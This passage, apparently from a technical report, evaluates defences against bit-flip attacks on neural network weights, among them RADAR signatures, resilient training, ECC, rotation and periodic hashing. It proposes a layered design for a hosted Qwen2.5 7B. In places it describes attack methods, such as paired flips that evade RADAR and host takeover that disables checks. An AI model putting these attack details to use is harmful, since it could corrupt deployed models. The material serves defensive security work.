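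Using smaller groups is also a simpler way to get the ResNet18 improvement. With groups of 256 weights, Li and colleagues recovered 64.96% accuracy on a normally trained network after ten chosen bit flips, almost the same as the 64.88% here. The comparison is rough because the attacks differ in length, but smaller groups would need only about 6 kilobytes of extra storage. For a developer who doesn't otherwise need Hessian-aware training, that is much less work than retraining the network.

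Pranto and colleagues did not test either combination against an adaptive attacker, such as one who knows the decoys' positions or RADAR's key. Liu and Chen considered an attacker who knows the key, in normally trained language models protected by RADAR. They took three single flips that each ruined a model and added a second flip to each, so that the signature stayed the same. Each pair did the same damage as the original flip, and RADAR detected none of the pairs. Such pairs might do less harm to a resilient model, but RADAR would still miss them.

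### Guarding every erratic weight

The argument that a resilient model has fewer weights to guard is weaker if the operator wants to guard every erratic parameter. In ResNet50, Hessian-aware training reduced the published share from 43.35% to 36.59%:

(43.35 − 36.59) / 43.35 = 15.6%

The check would therefore cover only about 16% fewer weights. The exact counts give the same reduction, from 5,283,102 erratic parameters to 4,459,141 among those tested. This reduction is too small to explain why ResNet50 needed 80% fewer decoys. A more plausible reason is that an attack needs more flips.

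The saving in memory reads would be smaller still. GPUs generally read memory in blocks of at least 32 bytes, enough for eight 32-bit weights. If erratic parameters are scattered at random, the chance that a block contains none is 0.5665⁸, or 1.1%, after normal training and 0.6341⁸, or 2.6%, after Hessian-aware training. The check would have to read about 99% of the blocks in the first case and 97% in the second.

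The operator would also have to find the erratic parameters, and an exhaustive search is impractical for all but the smallest networks. Pranto and colleagues say they adapted RADAR to store signatures for erratic parameters. However, storing two bits for every 512 weights across the whole network would take the same 5.6 kilobytes they report for the normal ResNet18, so their figure doesn't show that leaving out the other weights saves storage. When more than a third of the weights are erratic, checking all the weights makes more sense.

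### How they could interfere

Trained resilience and integrity checks could also weaken each other. The conflicts below are inferences from how the methods work, not results from tests of the combinations.

Resilient training can make bit flips harder to detect from a network's outputs, because each flip does less damage. HammerDodger, for example, compares a network's scores with recorded ones. If it raises an alarm only when the distance between them exceeds 6, and training reduces the distance that a flip causes from 12 to 6, it misses the flip. The flip stays in memory, and an attacker can add more before anyone notices. The operator could lower the threshold, at the risk of more false alarms. A hash of the weights avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the outputs.

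Training can also change which parts of a network most need protection. In the ten-class ResNet18, 44.86% of the final layer's weights were erratic after normal training, compared with 40.07% in the convolutional layers. Hessian-aware training reversed the order, with 25.80% in the final layer and 33.57% in the convolutional layers. An operator who had decided before Hessian-aware training to check the final layer would then be checking the less sensitive part. Measuring sensitivity after training is finished, and only then choosing what to check, avoids this problem.

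Decoys also increase the curvature that Hessian-aware training tries to reduce. Enlarging a decoy's activation by a factor of c and shrinking its outgoing weights to match multiplies the curvature along each of those weights by c². If the developer adds the decoys before Hessian-aware training, the training may remove what makes them attractive. If the developer adds them afterward, the brief retraining that creates them could undo some of the flatness. In the NeuroPots experiment, any such conflict was too weak to prevent an overall improvement.

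Repair can do more harm than the errors if the model already tolerates them. Liu and Chen also ran their random-error trials on the same four language models with RADAR. The models failed in at most 3.4% of trials without a defence, but in every trial with RADAR. At the error rate in these trials, about 14% of groups of 512 weights contain at least one flipped leading bit, and RADAR sets most of those groups to zero, which removes so many weights that the model can no longer predict text.

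The rotated models never failed in these trials, even with all the errors left in place. Adding RADAR's repair, which zeroes good weights along with bad ones, could therefore make them worse. A better combination would use the signatures only to detect errors, then reload the correct weights. The error rate in this experiment was far higher than any measured on a GPU, and zeroing would do less harm after a handful of flips, but any repair that discards good weights carries the same risk.

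### Selective protection

A small number of weights may account for much of the damage from an attack, even when millions are erratic. If so, an operator can protect those few with extra copies or an error-correcting code. Galil and colleagues tried protecting 1% of the weights and also a far smaller share. The table shows the average relative accuracy drop after up to ten chosen flips.

| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights | About 1% of weights |
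|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 89% | 59% (100 weights) | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 94% | 39% (250 weights) | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16, an image transformer | 82% | 41% (900 weights) | 0.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% (30 weights) | 44% |

Three copies of 250 weights in 32-bit format take up only 3 kilobytes, so this method reduces the damage using little memory. But they don't specify whether the attacker in the test knew which weights were protected. An adaptive attacker would search the unprotected weights, and the MobileNet-V2 results show that corrupting those can be enough to damage the model.

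Selection can also work by layer. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) used software to flip single bits in the weights and intermediate results of three language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights. Errors did the most damage in layers that compress many values into fewer, probably because compression concentrates the error. Layers that expand the number of values spread the error out. In one compressing layer of the Phi model, an error in the intermediate results lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 84% to 76.8%.

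Huang and colleagues therefore proposed checksums for only two kinds of layer: those that compress the data and those that produce the attention mechanism's output. These layers account for 31% to 32% of the matrix multiplication in the three models. On four tests, protecting them prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from errors. The researchers estimated the overhead from the number of calculations and did not measure the added time.

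As described, this checksum would detect mistakes in the multiplication but miss a flip in a stored weight. It adds up the inputs across requests, multiplies the totals by the weights, and compares the result with the sum of the outputs. Suppose two requests have the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the weights are 3 and 5. The outputs are 13 and 14, which add up to 27. Adding the inputs first gives (4, 3), and 4 × 3 + 3 × 5 is also 27. If a bit flip changes the stored 5 to −123, the outputs become −243 and −114, which add up to −357. Multiplying the added inputs by the same wrong weights gives 4 × 3 − 3 × 123, which is also −357, so the check passes.

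To detect a stored error, the operator could add up the weights for each input before deployment and keep the totals as reference signatures. If the first output has weights 3 and 5 and the second has weights 1 and 2, the totals are 3 + 1 = 4 and 5 + 2 = 7. For the inputs (1, 2), the correct outputs are 13 and 5. Their sum, 18, matches the value calculated from the totals, 1 × 4 + 2 × 7. After the flip, the outputs add up to −238 instead, which reveals the error. The GPU would read each weight only once, during the normal calculation. With floating-point numbers, the comparison has to allow for rounding, so a very small change could go undetected.

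The best layers to protect also depend on the kind of error. When Huang and colleagues tested random errors, those in the intermediate results did the most damage in the last three or four blocks of the model. The three single-bit failures that Liu and Chen traced were near the beginning, and none was in the two kinds of layer that Huang and colleagues protected, so protection chosen using random errors would have missed all three.

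Each of those three failures also involved a weight attached to an input in the top 0.3% of its layer by size. A selective check could cover the weights attached to such inputs, but combining it with rotation would make little sense. After rotation, recreating one of the failures required changing between 512 and 4,095 weights, so the operator would have to check a much larger share of the model to get the same coverage.

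Huang and colleagues also tried to make the sensitive layers more tolerant of errors by running Phi's compressing layers with 8-bit integers. This raised accuracy on a science test from 81.76% to 83.01% with an error in every answer, but lowered it from 85.20% to 84.39% without errors. On these figures, the change would raise overall accuracy only if errors affected more than about 39% of answers. A check that leaves the model unchanged is the better choice when errors are rare.

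### ECC with training or rotation

Rahaman and Bhunia's tests of LEAN provide better evidence for combining defences than the tests with NeuroPots and RADAR. With an error-correcting code protecting its most sensitive weights, a ten-class ResNet-18 had 95% accuracy after 200 chosen bit flips if it was trained with LEAN, and 26% if it was not. With LEAN training but no code, it had failed by 50 flips. The benefit of combining them was less consistent on language models.

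ECC in the memory hardware covers all the weights, so training doesn't reduce how many weights ECC has to protect. Training helps when ECC miscorrects a triple flip and leaves four wrong bits within 16 bytes. In a 16-bit model, several of those bits could fall in the same weight. Huang and colleagues found that two random flips in one weight did somewhat more harm than one. Phi's average accuracy over 13 tests was about 65.5% without errors, 64.0% with one flip and 61.9% with two.

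A rotated model should usually tolerate four wrong bits in its 8-bit weights. Rotated Qwen2.5 7B remained usable after 100 chosen flips. An attacker would therefore need many silent errors in the same running copy, which ECC makes very hard to accumulate. In the GPUThor test with ECC on, 94 of the 95 multi-bit errors forced a reset, after which the operator must reload the weights. If errors occur in random order at that ratio, the chance of two silent ones before the first reset is about 1 in 9,000.

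This estimate is rough because it uses a single silent error, and an attacker who already knew which cells produce such errors would be more likely to succeed. It also assumes that the errors fall in weights the rotation protects. But it suggests that ECC and rotation would work well together, since ECC prevents errors from accumulating and a rotated model fails only when there are many.

### A layered design for one language model

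Suppose a company runs a chat service with its own fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B. It stores most of the weights as 8-bit integers and rents a whole A6000 card. The model takes about 9 gigabytes, including the quantization step sizes and the tables that convert between tokens and numbers. The company could use five layers of protection.

| Layer | What it stops | What remains | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
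| Signed model file | A damaged or altered file | Changes after loading | About 16 seconds at start-up |
| No other customers on the card | Rowhammer from their programs | Random faults and hostile software in the company's own system | None |
| ECC | Corrects single flips and detects nearly all double flips | Rare silent errors, and outages after detected ones | Up to 10% |
| Rotation | Severe damage from a few flips in the rotated weights | Flips in step sizes, normalization layers and token tables | 4.8% per generated token |
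| Hash of the whole model every 10 seconds | Any lasting change to the stored model | Up to 10 seconds of wrong answers | 0.12% |

The start-up time assumes that a CPU hashes 100 gigabytes in three minutes. The card can read about 768 gigabytes per second, so a full hash of 9 gigabytes takes at least 12 milliseconds. The figure for the slowdown from rotation comes from an H200 and could differ on this card. If the slowdowns multiply, each token takes up to about 15% longer.

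Hashing the weights every 10 seconds adds much less overhead than checking them for every token. Liu and Chen implemented RADAR's check on an H200 and found that it made generation 123% slower for this model. This fits the earlier calculation that reading the weights twice about doubles the time per token.

The company has to rotate and quantize the model before computing the reference signatures, because both steps change the stored bytes. The hash should also cover the rotation instructions, including the working copy that the software creates when it starts. The signatures should be stored outside the GPU's memory. After a mismatch, the software should stop sending text to users, reload the model and alert an administrator. Copying 9 gigabytes back to the GPU takes about 0.3 seconds.

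If a cosmic ray flips one bit, ECC corrects it and the service continues. If two bits in a block flip, the card detects the error and needs a reset, so the service goes down for a while. If three bits flip and ECC miscorrects them, the rotated model will probably keep giving sensible answers until the hash check finds the error, five seconds later on average. If the same error hits a step size, rotation doesn't help, and users may see nonsense until the next check.

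On this card, the company could reasonably leave out rotation. The GPUThor test with ECC on produced one silent error in about 96 hours of attack, alongside dozens of resets that an operator would notice. Rotation makes every token 4.8% slower, which is a lot to accept for limiting the damage during the few seconds before the hash detects such an error.

Rotation would be much more useful on a similar card without ECC. At GPUThor's highest rate on the A6000, about 1,500 flips an hour, roughly four bits could flip between two checks. That many flips can ruin some unprotected language models if an attacker chooses the bits, but the rotated version of this model withstood far more. An attacker who already knew which cells to use could work faster, so the company might also need to check more often.

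Some errors would get past all five layers. The hash doesn't cover the KV cache, which changes as the model runs, or the CPU code that runs the service. Hostile software on the company's own machine could also take control of the host, as GPUThor did with ECC enabled, and then disable the hash.
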